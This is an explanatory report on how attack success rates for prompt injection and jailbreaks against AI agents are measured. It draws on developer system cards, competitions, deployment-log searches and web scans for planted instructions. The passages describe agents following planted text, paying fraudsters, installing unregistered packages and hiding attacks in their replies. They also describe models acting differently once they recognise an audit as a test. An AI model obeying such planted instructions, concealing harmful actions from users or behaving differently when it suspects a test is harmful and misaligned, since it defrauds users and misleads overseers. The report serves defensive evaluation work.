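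The number of successful attacks therefore doesn't show how many weaknesses an agent has. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded against Opus 5, all in the same scenario. They could be 15 versions of one attack or several different attacks. Counting scenarios doesn't give the number of weaknesses either, because one approach might have worked in all 13 coding scenarios where attacks succeeded. To count weaknesses, a developer would have to group the attacks by approach and then check whether training the agent against one group stops the others.

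### Differences between developers' reports

OpenAI reports how often its models resist attacks, while Anthropic reports how often attacks succeed. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the resistance rates OpenAI published on October 7, which were 99.99% for direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection. The attacks therefore succeeded 0.01% and 2.87% of the time, making the indirect success rate almost 300 times the direct one. An average across both types could look excellent if most of the test attacks were direct.

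For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the security company NeuralTrust quotes OpenAI's scores as 1.000 for connectors (ready-made links to outside services) and 0.910 for function calling (the model's use of tools that a developer has defined). The second score implies that about 9% of attacks succeeded. In Anthropic's card, a single attempt against the same model succeeded 3.1% of the time. The threefold difference is unsurprising because OpenAI and Anthropic used different attacks and scenarios, but a customer who saw only one of these figures could get quite a different impression of the model from one who saw only the other.

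The number of attempts matters even more. VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical computer-use test succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The 200-attempt rates match 11 and 8 out of 14, and the computer-use test in the Opus 5 card has 14 scenarios, so they probably give the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

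Reports also differ in how much of the product they cover. Safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. In a browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured attack success rates of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic ran the browser test of Opus 5 inside Claude Cowork, a customer product, and published results with no safeguards and with auto mode. But Cowork always runs with probes, so customers who use it without auto mode have a level of protection somewhere between those two configurations, and the system card has no figure for it.

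Even one company's reports are hard to compare over time. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 without safeguards resisted all 200 attempts to hijack it in a constrained coding environment. In the Opus 5 card, attacks on the later Opus 4.8 succeeded in 38 of 40 coding scenarios when the model wasn't using extended thinking. The difference is more likely due to a harder test than to coding agents becoming much easier to hijack.

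Published figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 less than four months after the Opus 5 card. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as one underlying model with different safeguards against misuse. A test of the underlying model without safeguards covers both products, but a test with safeguards on might cover only one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the system card again has a section on prompt injection.

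### Why developers' tests are useful, and why they aren't enough

Unlike outsiders, developers can switch each safeguard on and off, test versions that nobody else has, and repeat a test as often as their budget allows. The coding results in the Opus 5 card come from 112,000 attempts across seven model settings, each tested with and without probes. That is about two-fifths as many attempts as all participants made in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed.

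Developers can also fix the problems they find. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of one case, in which OpenAI's tests showed that the two models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, and the company adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. A member of the public who finds the same problem after release has to report it and wait for a fix, while others may already be exploiting it.

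Fixes can make an agent worse at ordinary tasks, and an attack success rate doesn't show this. When He and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the two collections of attacks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40.21% to between 15.46% and 29.90%. An agent that does very little is hard to hijack, so a developer that reports a fall in attack success should also report how well the agent still does its job.

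The main reason not to rely on developers' tests is that an attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the agent. A company can get a low rate by building a robust agent or by testing it with a weak attacker, and readers can't tell which from the published number. This can happen without cheating, because a team that has spent months defending against certain attacks will naturally think of those attacks when it writes the test. Outside tools like Shade help, but Anthropic and Reflection both use it, so a blind spot in Shade could affect both companies' results.

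Companies also choose when to change a test. Anthropic had a good reason to retire ART, as did OpenAI to remove the jailbreak prompts that all its models already handled safely. But results from before and after each change can't be compared directly, and outsiders can't rerun the old test on the new model if the attacks are private.

Developers also choose what to publish. Most developers of the agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed disclosed no internal safety results, and those that did may have published them because the results were good. Anthropic's card includes some unflattering figures, such as the 29.7% for Mythos 5 in the browser, which makes it more believable, but readers still cannot tell which tests a company ran and left out.

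A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2's general behavior, 43% of transcripts showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behavior changed or in which direction. These audits were not injection tests, but an agent that suspects a test has a reason to look harder at a strange email, which would make its measured attack success rate too low.

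## What do logs of real use and scans of the web show?

Deployment logs record what users asked and what the model or agent did. Because these users are doing their own work, the logs can reveal failures that no tester thought to look for. The agent also has fewer cues that it is being tested. Scans of the web show how much text on public pages is meant to give agents orders. Neither logs nor scans have yet produced a figure for how often attackers hijack agents in everyday use.

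### Searching conversations for failures

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches ChatGPT conversations for failures it hasn't anticipated. The method relies on users complaining or just becoming more upset when a model fails them, and on another model detecting that reaction and tracing its cause.

The search starts with past conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A reasoning model, which Sheahan calls an AI judge, finds conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. It then checks whether something ChatGPT did wrong might explain the change, and quotes the evidence. Models group the diagnoses by theme so that OpenAI's staff can see patterns across millions of conversations in many languages.

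In one conversation, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data but didn't make clear how much. ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows, and the user ran it and lost everything. The judge could hardly have identified the failure without the user's complaint, because the code matched one reading of the request. In another conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to finish a job in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours.

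Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This helps OpenAI decide which conversations to examine first, but checking only those where the user's mood worsened could miss most violations. If 5% of conversations were of this kind, for example, they would make up just under 10% of the conversations with violations. Sheahan doesn't give the share of conversations in which mood worsened, or the violation rate in either group, so the real figure is unknown.

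OpenAI checked whether the judges could detect known differences between its models from the conversations alone, and they could. For example, they found fewer untrue statements from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, and a less colloquial tone, which matched what users had been saying on social media. The check is sensible, but a difference that users have already noticed is easier to find than an unknown failure.

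### From flags to a failure rate

A list of diagnosed failures helps developers fix them, but measuring a failure rate takes more work, starting with choosing which users and dates to include.

Anthropic's study of Claude Code used about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That is fewer than two sessions per person, even though users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so a few very heavy users probably don't dominate the results. But developers release new models every few months, so a failure rate for the whole period might not hold for any one model. The sample also presumably leaves out agents that run unattended, where a hijack is most likely to go unnoticed.

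Users' consent also affects the sample. Sheahan's search covers only people who let OpenAI use their data, and someone planning to misuse an agent has good reason to opt out. Businesses, the customers most likely to connect an agent to a company's email and files, often negotiate contracts that keep their data out of such research.

Developers then have to protect the people in the sample. Sheahan's published examples are paraphrases, with direct quotes redacted and other languages translated into English. For larger studies, a model can summarize each session without identifying details, and a program can group the summaries so that analysts see only patterns shared by many users. This works well for learning what people use agents for, but it is a poor way to find hijacks, because one attack on one user may never form a group large enough for analysts to see.

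Running a reasoning model on every session is expensive, so developers look for cheaper ways to narrow the search. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the data most worth evaluating. If a simple classifier filters the sessions first, any failure it misses never reaches the better model.

People also need to check the flags. Sheahan compared the judges' severity scores, from 0 to 7, with human experts' labels on a test set drawn from real conversations and red teaming. GPT-5 outperformed the older o3, which outperformed the still older o1, both at finding real problems and at avoiding false alarms. The test set contained a higher share of bad behavior than ordinary traffic, which makes it efficient for comparing judges but makes their flags look more reliable than they would be in real use.

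This effect can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good sessions. In a test set where half the sessions are failures, 99% of its flags are correct. In a million real sessions with 1,000 failures, it flags 900 of the failures and 9,990 good sessions, so only 8% of its flags are correct. Reviewers who checked a random sample of the flags would discover this and could estimate that about 900 were real failures. The 100 missed failures are harder to find because they are scattered among roughly 989,000 unflagged sessions, and a reviewer would have to read nearly 10,000 of those to expect to find one. A developer that doesn't review unflagged sessions knows only the minimum number of failures.

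For hijacks, the developer also has to choose whether to calculate the success rate per session or per attack. Most sessions contain no hostile text, so a rate per session combines how often agents encounter attacks with how often those attacks succeed. A rate per attack would better measure the agent's resistance, but the developer would also have to count failed attacks, including those the agent ignored without comment.

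### What developers have published about agents

Sheahan's examples all come from ChatGPT conversations, and none involves a hijacked agent. Developers' published studies of agents mostly cover how people use them. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic analyzed millions of interactions from Claude Code and its public API. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls agents made through the API. Even with full access to those logs, a researcher would learn much more about hijacked coding agents than about hijacked shopping or banking agents.

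According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs of its internal coding agents over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of these alerts came from employees red teaming the agents, but without knowing how many, nobody can calculate a rate of accidental failures, let alone hijacks.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company found through real use and that its existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. After the failures, it paused access, wrote new tests based on them and added monitoring of whole runs before letting people use the model again. The main concern was unwanted actions by a persistent model rather than attacks by outsiders.

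No developer seems to have published a count of successful hijacks per session, per user or per hostile page that an agent read. Outsiders can't calculate one themselves and have to rely on what developers choose to release. The logs contain private conversations and business data that developers can't freely share, and developers may also be reluctant to tell attackers which attempts they noticed. Developers can still use the logs internally, for instance by replaying old conversations to forecast how a new model will fail.

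### Attacks that nobody complains about

Searching for unhappy users is a poor way to find jailbreaks, because a user whose direct attack succeeds gets what they wanted and is probably pleased. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user was trying to get past a content filter, and ChatGPT kept guaranteeing that its suggestions would work. The judges found the conversation because the suggestions failed and the user became frustrated.

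In another example, ChatGPT helped a user write a message asking someone for a gift card, a common request in romance scams. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", the conversation stood out only because the user's messages expressed distress, possibly as part of the scam.

Indirect attacks have the opposite problem, because a victim who doesn't know about the attack won't complain. If the agent's reply hides the attack, as Dziemian and colleagues required in their competition, the user will appear satisfied to a judge that reads only the conversation. Sheahan reports that the judges sometimes found problems that users seemed unable to notice. But those conversations had also deteriorated, so something had upset the user, though not necessarily the problem the judge found.

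A record of tool calls lets the judge compare what the user asked for with what the agent did. But many agents run on the user's own machine or in another company's software, so the model's developer might see a call that sends a file to some address without knowing whether the address belongs to a colleague or a thief. The user may discover the harm weeks later, perhaps in a bank statement, and never connect it to the agent.

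### Counting planted instructions on the web

Researchers can search public pages for hostile text without access to private logs. Most use Common Crawl, a free archive that publishes monthly copies of two to three billion pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

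The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injection attempts and found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches, labeling near-identical cases together and reading the difficult ones individually. They accepted any match in an HTTP header without further review. Headers are lines of technical information that a server sends with a page, and browsers don't display them, so these phrases are unlikely to be there for an innocent reason.

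After this review, 12,075 planted instructions remained, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about one in 124,000 pages and one in 87,000 hosts.

The study's headline total is higher, at 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts, because Khodayari and colleagues also searched for the same kinds of phrases on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The additional 3,312 instructions help show what people plant and why, but not how common planting is, because these searches returned only matching pages. The searches also supplied 1,757 of the 2,042 hosts, so dividing all 2,042 by the 24.8 million hosts in the archive gives a rate about seven times too high.

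Even the number of hosts overstates how many people are placing these instructions. One template, with minor variations, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. It more plausibly came from shared software or a single operator than from a thousand website owners writing it independently. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions.

In other ways the count is too low, because the search missed unfamiliar wording, languages other than English, text inside images and pages behind a login. It also missed any site that shows hostile text only to AI agents and a normal page to everyone else. Some servers already identify AI bots, which would make this possible, though they don't necessarily show them different content. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of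 them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one.

It is harder to establish whether the amount of hostile text is growing. Google ran a similar scan on several versions of the archive, using its Gemini model to sort the matches before people reviewed them. It found that malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it published no counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or thousands.

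Planted instructions may be less durable than Khodayari and colleagues suggest. They call them highly durable because 66% of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already had one at that time. But they sampled only pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, which excludes pages whose owners had already removed one. When they checked again in January 2026, about a third of the instructions placed in pages' main content were gone.

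### What the instructions are for

Most instructions planted on the web differ from competition attacks in who plants them. In competition scenarios, a stranger typically plants instructions in someone else's email, review or code. Site operators were responsible for 80.6% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, while visitors' comments and posts accounted for only 1.8%. The rest came from contributions such as job advertisements on larger sites.

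Many operators seem to be trying to keep AI systems away. The combined set has 15,387 instructions, and each can belong to more than one category. About 8,900 are meant to disrupt the AI system, mostly by getting it to produce nonsense. About 4,100 are meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text from automated reuse, and about 3,100 to make a bot reveal itself. About 1,500 are meant to improve the reputation of a product, website or person, including 48 that promote a job candidate to hiring software.

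Only 13 instructions, on ten hosts, are attempts to steal secrets or the system's own instructions. Another 157 are attempts to make the system run a command, such as one that deletes data. Together they make up about 1% of the total. Google's scan similarly found many pranks, some attempts to influence search results, and few signs of the more advanced methods that security researchers have published.

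A scan's result depends on what the researcher counts as an injection. Khodayari and colleagues include a website owner's demand that AI systems not reuse a biography, if it is written as an order to the model. A researcher interested only in threats to users would exclude such demands and get a much smaller number.

Andrews separates the two more strictly. She works for Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents, and read the headers of 217 million responses from the September 2026 archive. Of the sites in the sample, 7,959 sent a header meant for an AI system, and almost all of these headers pointed to another resource, such as a file written for agents. Only 30 of those sites, fewer than one in 250, attempted an injection, and 22 of the attempts were pranks. The figure of 7,959 could easily mislead someone who sees it without this explanation. Because Signals Corps benefits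 when customers worry about hostile text, a result this low is more believable than an alarming one would have been.

Signals Corps also looked at llms.txt files, in which websites describe themselves for AI systems. Of the 113,457 sites in that scan, which Andrews lists alongside her own, two had files with injection attempts. The number is low even though these files seem a natural place for an attack, since they are meant only for machines to read.

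Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers a larger set, with 584,107 files. A search for known phrases flagged ten as serious injections. Staff read all ten and found that six were false alarms, including a blog and some software documentation that explained how language models work. The other four were genuine, but one was a security researcher's labeled trap and the others were jokes or attempts to make a point. The search also flagged 102 files with promotional instructions, such as telling the model to recommend a company's product. Khodayari and colleagues would probably have counted many of these as reputation manipulation, which would raise the total from four to around a hundred.

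| Scan | What it searched | Amount searched | Injection attempts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Web pages and headers, October 2025 | 1.2 billion addresses | 12,075, on 285 hosts |
| Andrews | Headers, September 2026 | 217 million responses | 30 sites |
| Signals Corps | llms.txt files | 113,457 sites | 2 sites |
| Common Crawl | llms.txt files, July 2026 | 584,107 files | 4 files |

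### Pages, visits and successful attacks

An agent that opened 20 random pages per task would meet one of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues counted in about one task in 6,200. But agents follow links and search results, which lead mostly to popular sites, and planted instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains than on obscure ones. Chang, Bao and colleagues point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that systems rarely retrieve planted text in response to ordinary questions unless the attacker designed it to be retrieved. Attackers who care about results will do that, so a few such pages could matter more than thousands that systems rarely retrieve.

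Some pages have no visitors. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) used traffic data from Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, to find out who reads llms.txt files. About 38,000 of the 137,210 domains had one, and 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026. If the same share applied to the four genuine injections found in Common Crawl, most likely none of them would be read in a given month.

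The other 3% of files received about 22,000 requests, and roughly 10% of those came from AI agents or services that support them. Claude Code was among the most frequent visitors. Another 12% came from tools and researchers studying the files, including a crawler that identified itself as a survey of prompt injection. A request shows only that software downloaded the file, and Linehan notes that the software may never have acted on the contents.

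Hostile text that does reach a model usually fails. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different planted instructions by asking 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received the page as plain text, which lacks the formatting that can show an instruction was hidden from human readers. The two commercial models followed the instruction in 5 of 800 runs.

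Some of the apparent resistance was failure to do the task. Small models produced an error in 16% of runs, often because the page was too long for them, and these runs count as not following the injected instruction. In six runs, a model recognized the instruction as an injection and followed it anyway. The models only wrote summaries and had no tools, so the test can't show whether an agent would have taken a harmful action, and many of the instructions didn't ask for one.

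The user's request can also affect whether an agent follows a site's instructions. In Andrews's tests, three Claude models running in Claude Code received instructions in headers during everyday tasks and didn't act on them by default. When the user had told the agent to follow the site's directions, it followed them in seven of nine runs. It's debatable whether those seven runs were hijacks, because the agent was doing what the user had asked.

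### Reported cases

Criminals have started to target agents, although most planted instructions are pranks or protests. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One used a fake documentation site to get coding agents to pay for a worthless software license, and also tried to defraud human developers. The other imitated a cryptocurrency service and tried to persuade agents that it was the real one. In both cases, the attackers manipulated search results to bring agents to their pages, so the rarity of such pages in a random crawl would have offered little protection.

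Zscaler then built its own agent and tested it on the sites with 26 models. Four of the models made the fraudulent payment. Two accepted the fake cryptocurrency site as genuine, but only when they had no trusted information about the real one. The campaigns confirm that attackers have tried this, and the tests suggest that some agents would have paid. Because the tests ran in a sandbox, they don't show that anyone lost money.

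Better evidence that agents inside real companies act on what they read comes from an experiment without a hostile instruction. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported on faulty documentation that companies had published for AI agents. According to Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, the researcher Alon Hertz had scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 sites, the documentation referred to software packages or domains that nobody had registered. Hertz published harmless packages under some of those names that only reported back when someone installed them.

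The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and dozens more followed from other large firms and startups. The packages also recorded which programs had installed them, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent. The companies had written their documentation in good faith, so the agents weren't jailbroken in the sense of following an attacker's orders. But a criminal could have supplied the packages, and the agents would have had no obvious reason to behave differently. Hertz could count only the installations, so nobody knows how many agents read the same documentation and installed nothing.

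## How is an attack success rate calculated?

An attack success rate depends on what testers count as a success and what they divide the number of successes by. These choices can change the rate for the same agent and the same attacks from 0.5% to 35%.

### Choosing the denominator

The overall success rate in the 2026 indirect injection competition was 3.2% per attempt and 12.8% per submission. The rates differ because participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging. Dziemian and colleagues calculate their published rates per attempt.

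The rate per attempt shows how much work an attack takes, here about 31 attempts per success. The rate per submission is harder to interpret because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit, so they had already discarded most of the obvious failures. The 12.8% therefore depends largely on how well they could predict the judges' verdict. If they had submitted more selectively, it would have gone up without any change in the agents.

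The 3.2% success rate per attempt counts the 203,954 attempts that participants didn't submit as failures, although no judge looked at them. This is mostly reasonable, because anyone with a working attack wanted credit for it. But some participants may have overlooked a success, which would make the rate slightly too low.

A tester can also calculate the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked. About 0.5% of the roughly 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants found a working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35.1%. The scenario rate measures how many of the agent's tasks a crowd could exploit if it had weeks to try. A company might care more about this number, since an attacker who finds one good attack can send it to thousands of people. But the rate counts a scenario the same whether one attempt succeeded or 50 did. More attempts can also raise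 the rate but never lower it, so it means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts per scenario.

Success rates per attempt and per scenario can rank models differently. In Anthropic's computer-use test, which covered 14 scenarios, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 (0.07%), each in a different scenario. Five succeeded against Opus 5 (0.18%), all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore did better per attempt but worse per scenario. Anthropic attributes the difference in attempts to noise, and a difference of one scenario is no stronger evidence. With larger numbers, though, a developer could truthfully report whichever rate made its model look better.

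Agents sometimes finish a task without opening the page that contains the attack. In its browser test of late 2025, Anthropic divided successes by the number of attacks each model encountered, because models take different routes through a website. If testers plant 100 attacks, and the agent reads 60 of them and follows six, the success rate is 10% of the attacks encountered and 6% of the attacks planted. The first rate is a better measure of the model's resistance, but the second is closer to what an attacker could expect because it includes attacks the agent never reads.

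### At least one success in k attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once, so developers often report an ASR within k attempts. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

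1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can be likely to work at least once over many attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time. Someone who sends it 392 times has about a 98% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

They also tried repetition on Llama 2 7B Chat, an old open-weight chatbot. They sent it 160 supposedly harmful requests, 50 times each, with the randomness of its word choice set high. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one of the 50 answers as harmful. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one answer each, although it used a different judge. Nobody had disguised or reworded the requests, so most of the increase probably came from repetition and added randomness.

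Figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 show how well the formula works for agents. In Anthropic's chart, as transcribed in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025), attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within one hundred. The figures come from ART, the benchmark based on the spring 2025 challenge, so they describe agents that use tools such as email, not coding agents. The attacks were "very strong", according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic explains that Gray Swan had picked attacks that worked on several models. An attacker without such attacks would do worse on the first attempt.

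The table compares the published figures with two calculations. The "equal chances" column applies the formula with a 4.7% chance of success in every scenario. The "unequal chances" column uses an invented mix in which attempts succeed 7.5% of the time in 63% of scenarios and never succeed in the other 37%.

| Attempts | Published rate | Equal chances | Unequal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
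| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

With equal chances, the formula gives a success rate that is somewhat too high at ten attempts and much too high at one hundred. It also overestimates the rate for the other four models in the chart.

### Why variation between scenarios lowers the curve

If a test has two scenarios and attempts succeed 5% of the time in both, the formula gives a 40% chance of success within ten attempts. If attempts instead succeed 10% of the time in one scenario and never in the other, the average for a single attempt is still 5%. But the chance of success within ten attempts is then 65% in the first scenario and zero in the second, for an average of 33%. By a hundred attempts, this average levels off at 50%, whereas with equal chances it would be above 99%. Extra attempts add little in a scenario where the attacker has probably succeeded already,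 and nothing in one where attacks never work.

The invented mix in the table fits the Opus 4.5 figures closely, but other mixes would too, and real scenarios surely vary more than those in the table. A hundred attempts are also too few to distinguish a scenario in which attacks never succeed from one in which they succeed once in 10,000 tries, so the 37% may not be safe from a very persistent attacker.

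Anthropic's coding test of Opus 4.5 shows a larger gap. With extended thinking, 0.3% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate within 200 attempts was 10.0%. Equal chances would have given 45%. If the test had 40 scenarios, as Anthropic's later coding tests do, all the successes came from four of them, where attempts succeeded about 3% of the time. The competition shows the same thing. At 0.5% per attempt and about 320 attempts per scenario, equal chances would have produced at least one success in roughly 30 of the 37 scenarios, and participants managed 13. (They didn't divide their attempts evenly, which accounts for some of the difference.)

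Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect when they sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chatbots. They used 49 settings and collected 49 answers to each request under each one. The average success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose substantially as they increased the randomness. Many requests that had almost never worked began to work occasionally, while others became less reliable. These changes roughly canceled out in the single-answer average, but a request that works occasionally is very likely to work at least once in 49 tries.

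Assuming equal chances can still give a good approximation when successes are rare and k is small. On Gray Swan's newer indirect injection benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. The formula predicts 0.7% within ten attempts and just over 1.0% within 15, and Anthropic reports 0.7% and 1.0%. In this range the formula gives roughly p times k, so variation between scenarios hardly matters unless a few of them are very weak. The formula is unreliable for much larger k. It predicts about 50% within 1,000 attempts, but if all five successes came from one weak scenario, the real figure would be far lower.

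Attempts may not be independent either. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better on later attempts than the formula predicts, and one whose account gets blocked after the third attempt will do worse.

Testers can avoid assuming equal chances by working from the results for each scenario. Suppose two of 200 attempts succeeded in a scenario. If a tester picks ten of the 200 at random, the chance of missing both successes is 190/200 × 189/199, or about 90%. The ASR within ten attempts is then about 10%, and the tester can average this figure over all the scenarios. This method ignores the order of the attempts, so it isn't suitable for an attacker who improves from one attempt to the next.

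### Deciding what counts as a success

When the forbidden action is a tool call or a mouse click, a program can check for it by comparing what the agent did with a pattern, as in the 2026 competition. The program always gives the same verdict on the same actions, but it detects only what its author anticipated. If the pattern covers one way of sending a file and the agent uses another, the program will record a successful attack as a failure.

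Many harms take too many forms for a simple pattern to catch, so testers often use a language model as the judge. Anthropic used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade its 2025 browser test and found that this judge missed almost no successful attacks but could count some failed attacks as successes.

Human reviewers are too slow to read every attempt, so they usually focus on those an automatic judge has flagged. After the browser test of Fable 5.1, in which 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded without safeguards, Anthropic manually verified that the successful attacks were all in low-severity scenarios. As with deployment logs, this kind of review can remove false alarms but won't find successes the judge missed.

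A success rate can also be misleading when the judge correctly applies a bad rule. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the 160 requests from the earlier study, which had treated any helpful answer as a violation of AI companies' policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were fine. A chatbot that helped with all ten would have had a 100% failure rate in that category, even though it was arguably allowed to answer most of them. Agent tests can have the same problem if the "forbidden" action is something a sensible user wouldn't mind.

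Stricter rules require more than the harmful action for an attack to count as a success. The 2026 competition also required the agent's reply to hide the attack, and this affected some models more than others. When Claude Haiku 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply met this requirement 41.9% of the time, compared with 37.1% for Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% for Opus 4.5. Dividing each model's overall success rate by these percentages gives a rough rate for the harmful action alone of 3.1% for Haiku, 2.7% for Sonnet and 2.1% for Opus. These rates are rough because a few scenarios checked only the action or only the reply. Attacks on Haiku succeeded 2.6 times as often as attacks on Opus with the concealment rule, and would have succeeded about 1.5 times as often without it. Much of the difference between the two models therefore came from what they told the user after the harmful action.

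A tester could also count an attack as successful only if the agent finishes the user's original task, since a user who doesn't get what they asked for may investigate. This lowers the rate, partly because an agent might obey the attacker but not be capable enough to finish the user's task. The tester would then record a failed attack, even though the agent did not resist it. AgentDojo avoids this by scoring the user's task separately from the attacker's goal.

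### Refusing and being unable

An attack can fail because the agent refused or ignored it, or because the agent tried to obey but made a mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool or mistyping an account number. Most published rates count all of these as failed attacks. But a better model will make fewer mistakes, so an agent that is safe only because of its mistakes could become dangerous after an upgrade, even if it is no more willing to obey attackers.

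In one test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the agent has to run a political influence campaign on simulated social media. The released model refuses. To measure ability separately from willingness, Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" version, which has had less training to avoid harm. Its median scores in the two scenarios were 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32. Anthropic concluded that this version would still need a lot of human direction in a real campaign, but it could clearly do much of the work that the released model refused.

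People outside the company rarely have access to a helpful-only version, but they can test whether the agent performs the same action when its user asks for it openly. If an agent can't mark an email as read for its own user, its failure to do so for an attacker isn't evidence of good security. Testers can also report refusals, unsuccessful attempts and software errors separately, which takes little extra work if they have saved the transcripts.

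### When the judge is wrong

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it reports as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly reports as successes. If a is the true success rate per attempt, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate a tester should expect to see is:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

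Suppose that 1% of attacks succeed, and that the judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 2%. In 10,000 attempts, the judge labels 90 of the 100 real successes as successes, along with 198 of the 9,900 failures. The reported success rate is therefore 2.9% (288 in 10,000), almost three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the reported successes are false.

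As with the flags on deployment logs, most reported successes are false alarms because real ones are rare: the FPR applies to 99 times as many attempts as the TPR does. False alarms make up more of the reported rate as agents get safer. An agent that resisted every attack would still get a score of 2%, and its developer could spend months trying to lower that score without effect. When attacks succeed often, the reported rate is too low. If half of them really succeeded, the reported rate would be 46%, because the judge would miss more real successes than it would add false ones. The two errors balance at a true rate of about 17%, and most current agents are well below that on a single attempt.

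A tester who knows the judge's error rates can estimate the true success rate by subtracting the FPR from the reported rate and dividing the result by TPR − FPR. In the example, this gives (2.88% − 2%) / 88%, or 1%, which matches the true rate. But when successes are rare, a small error in the FPR can change the result a lot. If the tester had estimated the FPR at 2.5% instead of 2%, the answer would be about 0.4%. Estimating the FPR that precisely requires people to check many failed attacks. They may also have to repeat the work for every model, because a judge that is accurate on one model's replies can misclassify another's. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an example in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

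False alarms distort scenario rates even more. Suppose a tester makes 200 attempts in each scenario against an agent that never fails, and the judge has an FPR of 2%. If the judge's mistakes are independent, it will report at least one success in 98% of the scenarios. With an FPR of 0.1%, the figure would still be 18%. Real judges tend to make the same mistake about similar replies, so the effect would probably be smaller, but a test with hundreds of attempts per scenario still needs a judge with a very low FPR. A single flagged attempt can decide whether a scenario counts as broken, so it makes sense to have a person check it.

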